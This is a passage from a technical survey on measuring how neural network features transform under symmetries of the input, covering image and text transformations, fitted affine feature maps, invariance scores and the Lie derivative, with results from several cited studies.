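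One can test every element of a small finite group, but has to sample a continuous group, such as all rotations of the plane. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters rotate point clouds (lists of coordinates, which need no pixel grid) by multiples of a seventeenth of a turn, which gives 16 angles besides zero. These evenly spaced angles form a cyclic group, so one can still check that two rotations in succession match their composition. However, as in any cyclic group, frequencies above half the number of steps look the same as lower ones, so this sample only distinguishes frequencies up to 8.

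Groups of permutations are finite but can be enormous. A graph with 20 nodes has $20! \approx 2 \times 10^{18}$ relabelings. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, ask how many random elements one needs to approximate the average of a function over a whole group $G$. They prove that with probability $1 - \delta$, a sample of $m$ elements brings the error, relative to how much the function varies over the group, down to at most

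$$\frac{8}{3}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|G|/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For 20 nodes and $\delta = 0.05$, guaranteeing an error of at most one half takes about 1,300 relabelings. In measurements on a language model, the error with $m$ relabelings was close to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for every group size tested, so four relabelings would have been enough. The function being averaged can be a layer's feature vector, but the average gives only the part of the features that the group leaves unchanged.

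### Exact and approximate transformations of images

| Transformation | Group | On a square grid of $n \times n$ pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-turns | $C_4$ | exact |
| Flips together with quarter-turns | the eight symmetries of a square | exact |
| Whole-pixel shifts with wrap-around | $C_n \times C_n$ | exact, but leaves a seam |
| Whole-pixel shifts with padding | not a group | content is lost at the edge |
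| Rotations by any angle | all rotations of the plane | interpolation, and lost corners |
| Scaling | positive numbers under multiplication | interpolation, with cropping or padding |
| Hue turns by 120° | $C_3$ | exact |
| Hue turns by any angle | all rotations of a circle | rounding, and sometimes clipping |

Quarter-turns and flips only rearrange pixels. Whole-pixel shifts do too if the columns that leave one side return on the other, but a photograph then has a seam where its left and right edges meet, which probably never appeared in the network's training data. If the software pads the gap with black pixels instead, a shift three pixels to the right deletes the last three columns, and the shift back can't restore them. Another option is to crop both the original and the shifted image from a larger photograph. Both then look natural, but the new columns come from outside the first image,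 so the shift acts on the larger photograph and not on the network's input. The easiest solution is to use a small object on a plain background, where padded shifts lose nothing until the object reaches the edge.

Most other shifts and turns need values between the pixels, which software estimates by interpolation. Take a row of pixels with values $(0, 0, 8, 0, 0)$. Averaging each pixel with its left neighbour shifts the row half a pixel to the right and gives $(0, 0, 4, 4, 0)$. A second half-shift gives $(0, 0, 2, 4, 2)$, but two half-shifts should equal a whole-pixel shift, $(0, 0, 0, 8, 0)$. The half-shifts therefore don't compose correctly, even before any network is involved. Rotations by 45 degrees have the same problem, and they also push the corners out of the frame, which removes about 17% of a square image. Blacking out everything beyond the largest circle that fits in the square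 keeps rotations from pushing any of the remaining image out of the frame, but it discards about a fifth of the pixels.

Scaling is harder to treat as a group action. Enlarging an image pushes its margins out of the frame, and shrinking it merges pixels, so neither reliably undoes the other. The group of scalings also isn't compact, and an image of ordinary size can show only a small range of scales. If a researcher tests factors from 0.8 to 1.25, enlarging twice by 1.25 gives a factor of about 1.56, which is outside that range.

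Colour values have a limited range, so some hue rotations can't be undone. Rotating the hue by 120 degrees is exact, because it only cycles the red, green and blue values. For other angles, one method multiplies the three values by a matrix that rotates them about the grey axis. Rotating pure red, $(255, 0, 0)$, by 60 degrees gives $(170, 170, -85)$, and the software has to clip the negative value to zero. Rotating back doesn't restore the red, because rotation preserves the sum of the three values and clipping has raised it from 255 to 340. Converting to hue, saturation and brightness and changing only the hue avoids clipping, leaving only rounding errors.

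### Measuring the damage without a network

If the rotation routine damages the image, a perfectly equivariant network can appear to fail the test. To rule this out, Schlesinger and colleagues built networks that are equivariant by design under rotations from various cyclic groups. They rotated the input images in half-degree steps and compared the features before and after using a similarity score called CKA. CKA equals 1 when the two sets of features differ only by a rotation, reflection, or overall scaling of feature space. The error, 1 − CKA, dropped at the angles in each network's group and rose in between. Its peaks ranged from 0.04 for a network with 16 built-in rotations to 0.51 for one with none.

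Their control test applies the same score to the raw pixels of 128 handwritten digits and their rotated copies, without the network. The error was exactly zero at quarter-turns and between 0.00011 and 0.00013 at the other multiples of 22.5 degrees. The peaks are roughly 300 to 4,000 times as high, so the rotation routine can't account for them. At the same angles, a layer with 16 built-in rotations had an average error of 0.00037, about three times the pixel error. Both errors fell to zero, to five decimal places, when the grid grew from 29 × 29 to 113 × 113 pixels.

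This floor is valid only for CKA, which compares the pattern of similarities among the images, a pattern that barely changes when every image is slightly blurred. Schlesinger and colleagues also measured the distance between the features of a rotated image and the features that the known feature action predicts. At 114.6 degrees the relative error was 0.134, even though the network was equivariant by design and CKA was 0.9994. The digits also have empty corners, so photographs would probably give a higher floor. A similar control for distance measures is to turn each image twice by 45 degrees and compare the result with an exact quarter-turn.

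### Acting on the world and acting on the image

When a solid object is turned, its new image may depend on things that the old one doesn't show. As noted earlier, this happens when two objects differ only at the back, but it can happen even when the object's shape is fully known. If a plain mug's handle is hidden behind it, many orientations of the mug give the same image. A quarter-turn about the vertical axis brings the handle into view, and how it appears depends on where it was before, so no function of the first image can give the second.

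All rotations of space act on the mug, but only some of them act on its image. *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations* (2023) identifies these as the rotations that map the image plane to itself, turning the picture within its plane. Klee, Biza and colleagues (2022) point out in *Image to Icosahedral Projection for SO(3) Object Reasoning from Single-View Images* that designers therefore usually can't build the full symmetry into a network that takes flat images. Their network learns to project the image onto an icosahedron, and is only approximately equivariant. *Pose Estimation for Objects with Rotational Symmetry* (2018) describes the same limit in terms of shapes. Shapes that are equivalent from some viewpoint give equivalent images, but equivalent images can also come from shapes that aren't equivalent.

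A researcher can study such turns with a three-dimensional model by rendering the object before and after each turn and comparing the features. The turns form a group of transformations of the object, even if they do not act on the images. If no action on the features fits, the cause could be either the encoder or the images. To rule out the images, the researcher can print a pattern all the way round the mug so that every orientation looks different. The turns then act on this set of images, although no general formula for pixels describes them.

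Covering or cropping part of an image produces a result that the original fully determines, but the operation has no inverse, because two images that differ only in the removed part become identical.

### Transformations without inverses

Covering and cropping can still be part of a set that contains the identity and all compositions. Such a set is a *monoid* if composition is associative, whether or not inverses exist. Dean and colleagues prove that an agent's actions form a group exactly when every action is possible in every state and each action has a single inverse that works from all states.

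The second condition can fail even when the agent can return from every individual move. Dean and colleagues put a wall between the two top cells of their $2 \times 2$ wrap-around grid and let a blocked move do nothing. A step to the right from either top cell then ends in the top left, because the wall blocks the agent if it starts there and the step wraps around if it starts in the top right. The agent can return to its starting cell by doing nothing in the first case and stepping left in the second, but no single action works for both. Adding the wall raises the number of distinct actions from four to 26.

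The result also depends on how one treats blocked moves. If the agent may not attempt them, the walled grid has 59 distinct actions. In other worlds, forbidding impossible actions can instead lower the count. A ring-shaped world with one item to eat has 64 distinct actions if trying to eat where there is no item has no effect, and 20 if the agent can only eat where the item is.

The equivariance condition, $f(aw) = a\,f(w)$, is the same for a monoid as for a group because it doesn't involve inverses. When some actions are impossible in some states, Dean and colleagues replace this condition with a family of conditions, using a structure from category theory in which only some pairs of actions compose. In practice, a researcher would test each action only on the inputs that allow it.

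Transformations without inverses still let us predict something about the features, but less than a group would. For example, converting an image to grey twice has the same effect as converting it once. If a matrix $M$ describes the effect on the features, then $M^2$ must have the same effect on the features as $M$, so $M$ acts as a projection, which removes some directions and keeps the rest. But Maschke's theorem doesn't cover monoids, so the matrices aren't guaranteed to split into small independent blocks. It may therefore be better to remove transformations from the list until the rest form a group. In the walled grid, for example, staying put and moving vertically still form a group of two elements.

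### Names, dates and lists in text

Text consists of separate symbols, and some ways of exchanging them are exact. To swap Alice and Bob in a story, software has to make both replacements at once, because replacing Alice with Bob and then Bob with Alice leaves both characters called Alice. The pronouns may have to change too. Shifting dates by whole days gives a group, but shifting them by months does not, because shifting forward and then back may not restore the original date. In a non-leap year, one month after 31 January is 28 February, and one month before that is 28 January.

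Tahmasebi and Weber avoid most of these difficulties by transforming the structure behind a prompt, such as a numbered graph or a list of premises, and then writing it out in a fixed format. Paraphrasing the prompt instead can change that structure. In their tests, a paraphrasing model preserved the graph in 88% of its rewordings for 12 nodes and 67% for 24 nodes. Exact rewritings still strongly affect language models' answers. When Qwen2.5-7B counted the edges of 24-node graphs, it gave inconsistent answers across 16 rewritings for 94% of the graphs.

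Some rewritings should change the answer, such as permuting the options of a multiple-choice question, where the correct letter moves with its option. On 500 science questions, Tahmasebi and Weber took a vote over the model's answers to 16 permutations of each question. The vote was right 94.6% of the time when they first converted the letters back to the original order, and 24.4% of the time, about chance level, when they didn't. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) scores a similar kind of consistency for variable names. It renames the variables in $n$ ways, undoes the renaming in the model's outputs, and then counts the number $u$ of different outputs. The score is $1 - (u-1)/(n-1)$, which is 1 if all the outputs agree and 0 if no two do.

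In *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) study models that fill in missing symbols in a flexible order rather than from left to right. Their exact test uses the eight rotations and reflections of a Sudoku board. The model Dream-7B filled in 32 logically determined cells correctly in at least one of the eight views for 98.9% of the puzzles, but in all eight for only 17.4%. Their rewrites of code and mathematics don't form a closed group, so they compare individual pairs of problems they have checked for equivalence. Average accuracy can hide how much a model's answers change between equivalent problems. Renaming variables in mathematics problems raised the accuracy of LLaDA-8B from 28.5% to 30.2%, but its answers went from right to wrong on 8.1% of all problems and from wrong to right on another 9.8%.

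A transformation that is simple on the board can be hard for the network to handle. These models read a Sudoku board row by row as one sequence, so horizontal neighbours are one position apart and vertical neighbours are nine apart. A quarter-turn swaps horizontal and vertical neighbours, so an attention layer that compares positions by their distance in the sequence must treat distances 1 and 9 alike to be exactly equivariant. Hong and colleagues prove that the 161 possible offsets fall into three classes: zero, the other even numbers and the odd numbers. Standard position encodings don't meet this condition, although a full network could still learn the symmetry.

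These experiments measure outputs, and there is less evidence about hidden features. Two theoretical papers give conditions under which swapping words acts linearly on hidden features. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the columns of a matrix $E$ are the vocabulary's word vectors. If these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and $P$ is the matrix that permutes the words, then $EPE^{\mathsf T}$ maps each word's vector to that of its replacement. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) derives a linear map for renaming entities by assuming, among other things, that the features of a relational statement, its negation and its reversal lie on a single line. A whole vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens can't meet the first paper's condition, because the vectors have far fewer dimensions, but a small set of names may roughly meet it.

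Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, compared such predictions with the last-layer features of three open-weight models, using shifts of weekdays and permutations of colours. One set of prompts asks which primary colour mixes with a given one to make orange, green or purple. Exchanging red and yellow in these prompts leaves orange unchanged but swaps green and purple, so a consistent action must change the mixtures as well as the primaries. In an idealised model of training, prompts with the same answer have more similar features than prompts with different answers. The similarities among the six prompts were consistent with this prediction in all three models.

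## Fitting the feature change that matches an input change

After choosing a transformation $g$ and a set of images, a researcher looks for a rule that turns the features $f(x)$ into $f(gx)$. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) estimated such rules from data in three steps in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*.

1. Transform every image in a training set and compute the features of both versions.
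2. Find one matrix $A$ and one vector $b$ that bring $A f(x) + b$ as close as possible to $f(gx)$, on average over the images.
3. Measure the remaining error on new images.

A map of this form is called *affine*. The same $A$ and $b$ must work for every image. Without such a restriction, finding a map that fits would mean little, because a one-to-one encoder always has some feature action, however complicated. Affine maps are a natural choice because the simple classifier or layer that uses the features next usually starts with a linear operation.

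Step 2 amounts to minimising

$$\lambda R(A) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(gx_i),\; A f(x_i) + b\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the mismatch for one image, $R$ penalises complicated matrices and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Keeping the matrix simple

The penalty matters because $A$ can have far more entries than there are images. Lenc and Vedaldi first tried the method on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), hand-designed features that record the strength of the edges at each orientation in each cell of an image. They predicted a block of 5 × 5 cells in the transformed image from a block of 9 × 9 cells in the original, so $A$ had about a million entries, but they had only 1,000 training images. Ordinary least squares overfitted badly. Ridge regression, which penalises large entries, did better. The best method allowed only five nonzero entries in each row of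 $A$, so that each new feature depended on at most five old ones.

This sparse method works because the true matrix is often sparse. A half-turn only rearranges HOG features, so its matrix has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. Of the three methods, only the sparse one predicted the features of half-turned test images with zero error.

Knowing where image content moves simplifies the problem further. To predict the features at one position after a rotation, one can rotate that position backwards to find where its content came from, and use only the features near there. For rotations by 45 degrees, a neighbourhood of 3 × 3 cells gave the best results. Using this neighbourhood also reduced the fitting time for a 9 × 9 array from 281 seconds to 13.

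In a convolutional network, the same rule should apply at every position. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore built a *transformation layer*, which moves the features to their new positions and then applies the same small linear filters at every position to mix the channels (the maps that the network's filters produce). This layer has far fewer parameters to fit than an unrestricted matrix. For example, the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 13 × 13 positions and 256 channels, so an unrestricted matrix would have about 1.9 billion entries, while a bank of 3 × 3 filters has about 590,000.

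### Matching the features or preserving the classification

The most direct loss is the distance between the predicted features and the real ones. Lenc and Vedaldi also used a second loss, based on the network's own task. They split the network into early layers $f_1$ and later layers $f_2$, applied the inverse transformation to the image, and trained the map between the two parts to compensate:

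$$\ell\big(y_i,\; f_2(A f_1(g^{-1}x_i) + b)\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the loss used to train the classifier. For example, if the network receives an upside-down photograph, the map must turn the photograph's features into ones that the later layers can classify as if it were upright.

Minimising the two losses can produce different maps. Suppose one feature ranges from −100 to 100 but has no effect on the classification, while another ranges from −1 to 1 and determines it. A map that predicts the first feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the second has a tiny reconstruction error but ruins the classification. Conversely, a map trained on labels may produce features the network would never compute for an upright photograph, as long as the later layers still give the right answer.

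Lenc and Vedaldi found such a disagreement in AlexNet. For vertical flips in the first two convolutional layers, the sparse method needed fewer images, matched the features more closely and gave a similar classification error. From the third layer on, the map trained on the classification loss gave a much lower classification error, although the sparse map still had the smaller reconstruction error. So a low classification error shows that the later layers can use the mapped features, which is weaker than showing that $f(gx) = A f(x) + b$.

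### Results for AlexNet

AlexNet's top-1 error, the share of images for which its first guess is wrong, was 0.43 on normal photographs. The table gives the error on transformed photographs, first without a map and then with a map fitted at one of the convolutional layers.

| Position of the map | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Rotation by 90° | Shrinking by $\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
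| Layer 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Layer 3 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Layer 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

At the first layer, an affine map recovers almost all the accuracy lost to a vertical flip or a quarter-turn. At the fifth layer, it still recovers about three quarters of the loss for vertical flips and slightly less for quarter-turns. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers are more specialised, so they may not transform cleanly under changes that were absent from training. Horizontal flips hardly need a map, because a mirrored photograph usually looks like an ordinary photograph. The paper says the same of shrinking, but its results show that a map clearly helps there.

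Lenc and Vedaldi also used the fitted maps to identify invariant channels. Each row of the filter bank predicts one channel, and if that channel is invariant, the prediction should come almost entirely from the channel itself. They scored each row by dividing its length by its length without the channel's own entry. Starting with the highest-scoring rows, they replaced as many as they could with rows that only rescale the channel, while keeping the drop in classification performance within 5% relative to the fitted map. They counted the channels whose rows were replaced as invariant.

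At layer 5, 99.6% of the channels were invariant to horizontal flips, but only 18.4% were invariant to vertical flips. The share invariant to vertical flips did not grow steadily with depth. It was 55%, 18% and 34% in the first three layers. Because the transformation layer moves the features before it mixes them, "invariant" here means that a channel's map flips with the image without mixing with other channels. Given the 5% allowance, some of these channels may also change in ways that hardly affect the classifier.

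### Four edge detectors

Suppose, as in the opening example, that four units detect the same edge in four orientations. A researcher who doesn't know how a quarter-turn affects them can find out from a single photograph with features $(5, 1, 3, 1)$, by recording the features in all four orientations. The fitted matrix $M$ must map each orientation to the next:

$$M \begin{pmatrix} 5&1&3&1\\ 1&5&1&3\\ 3&1&5&1\\ 1&3&1&5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&3&1&5\\ 5&1&3&1\\ 1&5&1&3\\ 3&1&5&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

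The four columns on the left are linearly independent, so the only solution is the cycling matrix from the opening example:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The images have to vary enough to show what the map does in every direction of feature space. Pictures of the letter S, for example, would not be enough. A half-turn leaves an S unchanged, so $a_0 = a_2$ and $a_1 = a_3$, and clockwise and counterclockwise quarter-turns have the same effect on the features. Both $M$ and its inverse would fit perfectly, as would many other matrices.

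The *eigenvalues* of $M$ are the numbers $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Mv = \lambda v$. They solve

$$\det(M - \lambda I) = \lambda^4 - 1 = 0,$$

which gives $1$, $i$, $-1$ and $-i$. Each eigenvalue belongs to a combination of the four units that a quarter-turn multiplies by that number.

| Eigenvalue | Combination | Value for $(5,1,3,1)$ | Value after a quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
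| $1$ | $a_0 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3$ | 10 | 10 |
| $-1$ | $a_0 - a_1 + a_2 - a_3$ | 6 | −6 |
| $i$ | $(a_0 - a_2) + i(a_1 - a_3)$ | 2 | $2i$ |
| $-i$ | $(a_0 - a_2) - i(a_1 - a_3)$ | 2 | $-2i$ |

These combinations match the parts described earlier. The sum is invariant, and the last two rows give the pair $a_0 - a_2$ and $a_1 - a_3$, which rotates by 90 degrees.

Even in a layer with hundreds of features, a linear map that describes quarter-turns exactly has only these four numbers as possible eigenvalues. The number of times each one occurs determines how many copies of each irreducible part the layer contains. A fitted matrix's eigenvalues will only be close to these numbers. For example, a strong ridge penalty might shrink the matrix above to $0.9M$. The error for one quarter-turn is then only 10%, but four quarter-turns multiply the features by $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ instead of returning them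 to their original values.

### Checks on a fitted map

A small average error on the training images is not enough to show that a map describes a group action. Several further checks take little compute.

- Measure the error on images that played no part in the fitting, preferably of a different kind. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted rotation maps on images without cats and then used them to estimate the tilt of cat faces. With HOG features, the average error was 17.0 degrees, compared with 14.9 when they rotated the image and recomputed the features, and 23.8 for always guessing the same angle. (The maps were also about 22 times faster than recomputing.)
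- Compare the map with the identity map, which leaves the features as they are. If the features hardly change, the identity also has a small error, and the right conclusion is that they are nearly invariant.
- Fit the map again after shuffling the pairs, so that each image's features go with the transformed features of another image. The resulting error shows how well a map can do by chance.
- Apply the map for a quarter-turn four times to the features of new images, which should bring them back to where they started. For an affine map, this requires $A^4 = I$ and $(I + A + A^2 + A^3)b = 0$. A map that only adds a nonzero vector $b$ fails, because four steps add $4b$.
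- Compare maps for different elements of the group, such as a half-turn and two quarter-turns. If $F$ is the matrix for a flip, $FMF$ should equal $M^{-1}$, because flipping, turning and flipping back amounts to a turn in the opposite direction.

For the last two checks, comparing predicted features is better than comparing matrix entries, because the entries can take almost any value in directions where the features barely vary.

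The group rules also reduce the number of maps to fit. For a cyclic group, *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* needs only one matrix, whose powers give the maps for the other elements. Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, apply the same idea to a moving camera. If $M_r$ describes a turn to the right and $M_u$ a turn upwards, then $M_r M_u$ describes the diagonal movement that combines them, even if the training data contain no such movement. Because they trained the encoder and its maps together, on video from a car, they had to rule out an encoder that outputs zero for every image. They did so by penalising the map for one movement when it also fitted pairs of images from other movements.

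No single check is enough. The identity matrix, for example, passes the four-quarter-turn test perfectly, so one should look at the checks together and confirm that the features differ between images.

A poor affine fit, however, doesn't prove that the encoder lacks a feature action. Suppose we add a fifth feature, $(a_0 + a_1)^2$, to the four edge detectors. After a quarter-turn it becomes $(a_3 + a_0)^2$. The first four features determine this value exactly, but no affine map can compute it, because it contains the product $a_0 a_3$. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* tested a larger version of this problem on small binary images, with features that were exactly equivariant but included squares. The fitted affine map left a relative error near 0.7, compared with about 1.0 for shuffled pairs. Someone who saw only the 0.7 could wrongly conclude that the features were far from equivariant.

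### Fitted maps in newer vision networks

In *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026) applied the method to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. For each transformation, they rendered 3,000 pairs of images of a three-dimensional model, fitted the map to 80% of them, and reported $R^2$ on the rest. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the map does no better than always predicting the average.

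$R^2$ was between 0.78 and 0.80 for horizontal shifts, between 0.43 and 0.45 for rotations within the image plane, and between 0.27 and 0.36 for rotations that bring new sides of the object into view. Overfitting probably lowered these values, because each predicted feature has 769 coefficients fitted to only 2,400 training pairs. If the features were normally distributed, ordinary least squares would have a test error about 1.5 times that of the best affine map. The ranking of the transformations is still clear.

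Lyu and colleagues also fitted orthogonal maps, which can rotate and reflect the centred features but can't stretch or shrink them. For most rotations out of the image plane, $R^2$ was negative, which they take to confirm that no valid linear map exists. That conclusion is too strong, because ordinary regression can move an uncertain prediction towards the average and an orthogonal map can't. If the aligned features before and after a turn have the same spread and a correlation of 0.4, regression gives an $R^2$ of 0.16, while an orthogonal map gives $1 - (2 - 2 \times 0.4) = -0.2$. The negative scores are evidence against a good orthogonal map in the network's own coordinates, but a linear group representation need not be orthogonal in those coordinates.

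In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues tested composition by training one linear map for each of six small moves and then applying the maps repeatedly along random sequences of moves. The table shows the share of variance the predictions left unexplained after 5 and 20 moves.

| Network | Shifts | Shifts and turns within the image plane | Turns in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base (transformer trained with labels) | 0.06, then 0.15 | 0.34, then 0.45 | 0.75, then 0.88 |
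| DINOv2-Base | 0.09, then 0.19 | 0.22, then 0.34 | 0.60, then 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.03, then 0.09 | 0.22, then 0.31 | 0.65, then 0.84 |

The maps for shifts compose fairly well in all three networks, but the maps for three-dimensional rotations do not, and larger versions of the networks were hardly better. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a limit on computation. A transformer of fixed depth can't compute the product of arbitrarily long sequences of three-dimensional rotations, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds.

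But the encoder receives only the final picture, not the sequence of rotations. The rendering program has already carried out the rotations, so the encoder only needs to encode the pose in that picture. The maps were already poor for single rotations in three dimensions, which is a simpler explanation for the large errors after many rotations. The experiment shows that these networks don't represent such rotations linearly, but it leaves open whether a network of fixed depth could.

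Training can produce features for which linear maps work better. *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) learns features on which a finite group acts linearly. It trains on sets of samples that have all undergone the same transformation, and that transformation doesn't need to be specified.

In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues compared many existing image and speech networks by training a small network, or probe, to predict the features of a transformed input from the original features and the size of the change. For changes of hue, saturation and brightness, the most predictable features came from networks trained by contrastive learning, which typically teaches a network to give altered copies of an image similar features. Larger networks generally did worse than smaller ones.

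These scores need to be compared with those of the identity map. SimCLR, one of the contrastive networks, was trained with random colour changes, so its features may be predictable simply because they hardly respond to colour. Plachouras and colleagues also found that a probe given SimCLR's features before and after a change of hue estimated the size of the change poorly, which fits this explanation.

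The simplest version of their probe also can't represent a rotation of the colour circle. It has a single linear layer, so the size of the change can only add a vector to the prediction, while the matrix that multiplies the original features stays the same. Hue shifts of −0.5 and 0.5 are the same half-turn of the circle, but this probe gives them different predictions unless it ignores the size of the shift. A probe with more layers doesn't have this limitation, but it gives no matrix whose eigenvalues could be inspected.

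### Fitted maps in language models

In *LAG-XAI*, Mazurets, Barmak and colleagues (2026) studied paraphrasing, a change to text that doesn't obviously form a group. They used pairs of Twitter messages to fit one affine map from the features of sentences to those of their paraphrases, then used the map's error to separate real paraphrases from other pairs. The affine map reached an AUC of 0.771 and a nonlinear baseline reached 0.841, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, paraphrasing isn't a single transformation, since one sentence has many paraphrases. Paraphrases also tend to have similar features already, so the identity map should separate the pairs to some extent too.

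A change of instructions is easier to control because the researcher can keep the rest of the text fixed. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave three language models the same texts preceded by different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They also tested three models that take both images and text. For each pair of questions, they fitted maps from the features under the first question to those under the second. They began with maps that only add a vector, then allowed rotation and uniform scaling, then separate scaling of each axis, then any affine map, and finally used a small neural network. They measured each map's error on new texts or images, relative to the error from leaving the features unchanged.

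Adding one vector explained the largest share of the change. But this shifts all the features together and leaves the distances between texts unchanged, so it can't regroup the texts by emotion instead of topic. Affine maps were the first to come close to the grouping under the second question, and the neural network added less.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then tested the maps inside the models by running a model on the first question, replacing its features at one layer with the mapped ones, and running the remaining layers. Adding a vector often moved the answer towards the one the model gives to the second question, and each more flexible type of map brought it closer. This is stronger evidence than a low prediction error because it shows that the later layers can use the mapped features.

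These maps still don't form a group action. Exchanging the two questions gives a group with two elements, since a second exchange restores the original question. A single map for the exchange would have to take the features under each question to those under the other. Adding a nonzero vector $b$ can't do this, because two exchanges would add $2b$. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map in one direction only, so their results don't show whether a single affine map could work in both.

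## Measuring error when the expected feature change is known

Researchers who know in advance how the features should change can measure the error without fitting a map. They transform the input and take the difference between the new features and the expected ones. The simplest expectation is that a feature stays the same.

### Units that keep firing

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, tested single units for invariance. In their test, a unit fires when its value exceeds a threshold, and they set each unit's threshold so that it fires for 1% of random inputs. They then collect inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible, transform these inputs slightly, and record how often the unit still fires. The unit's score is

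$$S = \frac{L}{G},$$

where $L$ is the share of transformed inputs for which the unit fires and $G$ is the share of random inputs for which it fires. Without the division by $G$, a unit that always fires would get the best score. With the division, that unit scores only 1, while a unit that fires for 1% of random inputs can reach 100.

One version of the test uses videos, because they contain changes that are hard to program, such as an object rotating in three dimensions. The transformed inputs are the same part of the picture in frames up to five earlier or later. A unit that fires in 6 of these 11 frames on average has $L \approx 0.55$ and a score of about 55.

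Goodfellow and colleagues score a whole network by averaging only its best units, for example the top 20%. A network might use some units for an object's position and others for its identity, and an average over all units would penalise it for the units that track position. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues object in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) that the test has no method for choosing this proportion and no justification for the 1% threshold.

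In the stacked autoencoders of 2009, whose layers each learn to reconstruct their own input, depth alone raised invariance only modestly from the first layer to the third. Limiting how often units are active and penalising large weights had a larger effect, raising the invariance score of a one-layer network from 25.9 to 32.4. A convolutional network that pooled neighbouring positions improved much more between its two layers, from 15.2 to 23.0 for shifts in videos and from 10.7 to 19.3 for 3D rotations. But each second-layer unit also covers a larger part of the image (31 × 31 pixels instead of 11 × 11), which may account for some of the gain.

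The test can't detect when units exchange roles, because it scores each unit only on its own response. In the example with four edge detectors, a quarter-turn lowers the first unit's response from 5 to 1, so that unit may stop firing. The second unit's response rises from 1 to 5, exactly matching the first unit's original response.

### Channels that exchange roles

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, give each channel of a layer two scores. For a quarter-turn, they compute the channel's map for the turned image. The invariance score is the correlation of this map with the same channel's original map, turned by 90 degrees. The equivariance score is the best correlation with any channel's turned map:

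$$E_c(g) = \max_{c'}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(f(gx)_c,\; g\,f(x)_{c'}\big).$$

The paper's formula for invariance omits the rotation of the original map, but the paper's check with rotationally symmetric filters works only if that map is rotated. If a layer contains four rotated copies of an edge filter, each channel has an equivariance score of 1 and usually a much lower invariance score.

Earlier studies often used cosine similarity, which depends on the average values of the maps. For example, the maps $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding 10 to every value raises it to 0.995. Their correlation is −1 in both cases. This difference matters when comparing layers, because average activation varies with depth. In one trained network, average activation had a correlation of 0.63 with the cosine-based scores but only 0.11 with the correlation-based scores.

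Bruintjes and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits. In the early and middle layers, the equivariance scores for rotation were much higher than the invariance scores, so these networks had learned rotated versions of the same filter in different channels. Training on rotated digits made a clear difference only in the last layers. For shifts in larger networks, the two scores were equal, which means that moving the image did not move responses from one channel to another.

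They also found that wider networks had lower equivariance scores for shifts in their hidden layers. Chance matches can't explain this, because a wider layer has more channels to choose the best match from, which by itself would raise the score.

The score can be low even when the features change by a simple linear rule. Suppose a channel's new map is the sum of two old maps that are uncorrelated and equally strong. A matrix describes this change exactly, but the new map's best match among the old maps has a correlation of only 0.71. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, object more generally that averaging over channels treats them as independent, although networks often spread information about geometry over many channels.

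### The Lie derivative

The matching score works only for transformations that move map positions exactly onto one another, such as quarter-turns and whole-pixel shifts. Gruver and colleagues instead measure the effect of arbitrarily small transformations. Let $g_t$ be a transformation that grows continuously with $t$, such as a rotation by the angle $t$, where $g_0$ leaves the input unchanged. Their method has three steps.

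1. Transform the input slightly and compute the output, $f(g_t x)$.
2. Undo the change that the output should have undergone.
3. Find how fast the result changes with $t$ at $t = 0$.

The result is the *Lie derivative* of $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\bigg|_{t=0} \rho_2(g_t)^{-1} f\big(\rho_1(g_t)x\big).$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the action on the input and $\rho_2$ is the expected action on the output. If $f$ is equivariant, step 2 always recovers $f(x)$, so the derivative is zero. The *local equivariance error* is the average squared length of the derivative over a set of images, divided by the number of outputs $d$:

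$$\mathrm{LEE}(f) = \frac{1}{d}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\mathcal{L}f(x)\|^2.$$

Automatic differentiation can compute the derivative without a step size, but the researcher must still choose $\rho_2$, the expected feature change. Gruver and colleagues expect a classifier's outputs to stay the same and a layer's maps to move with the image. If transforming the image also permutes the channels, this expectation is wrong and the error can misrank models, as *Measuring Learned Equivariance* found.

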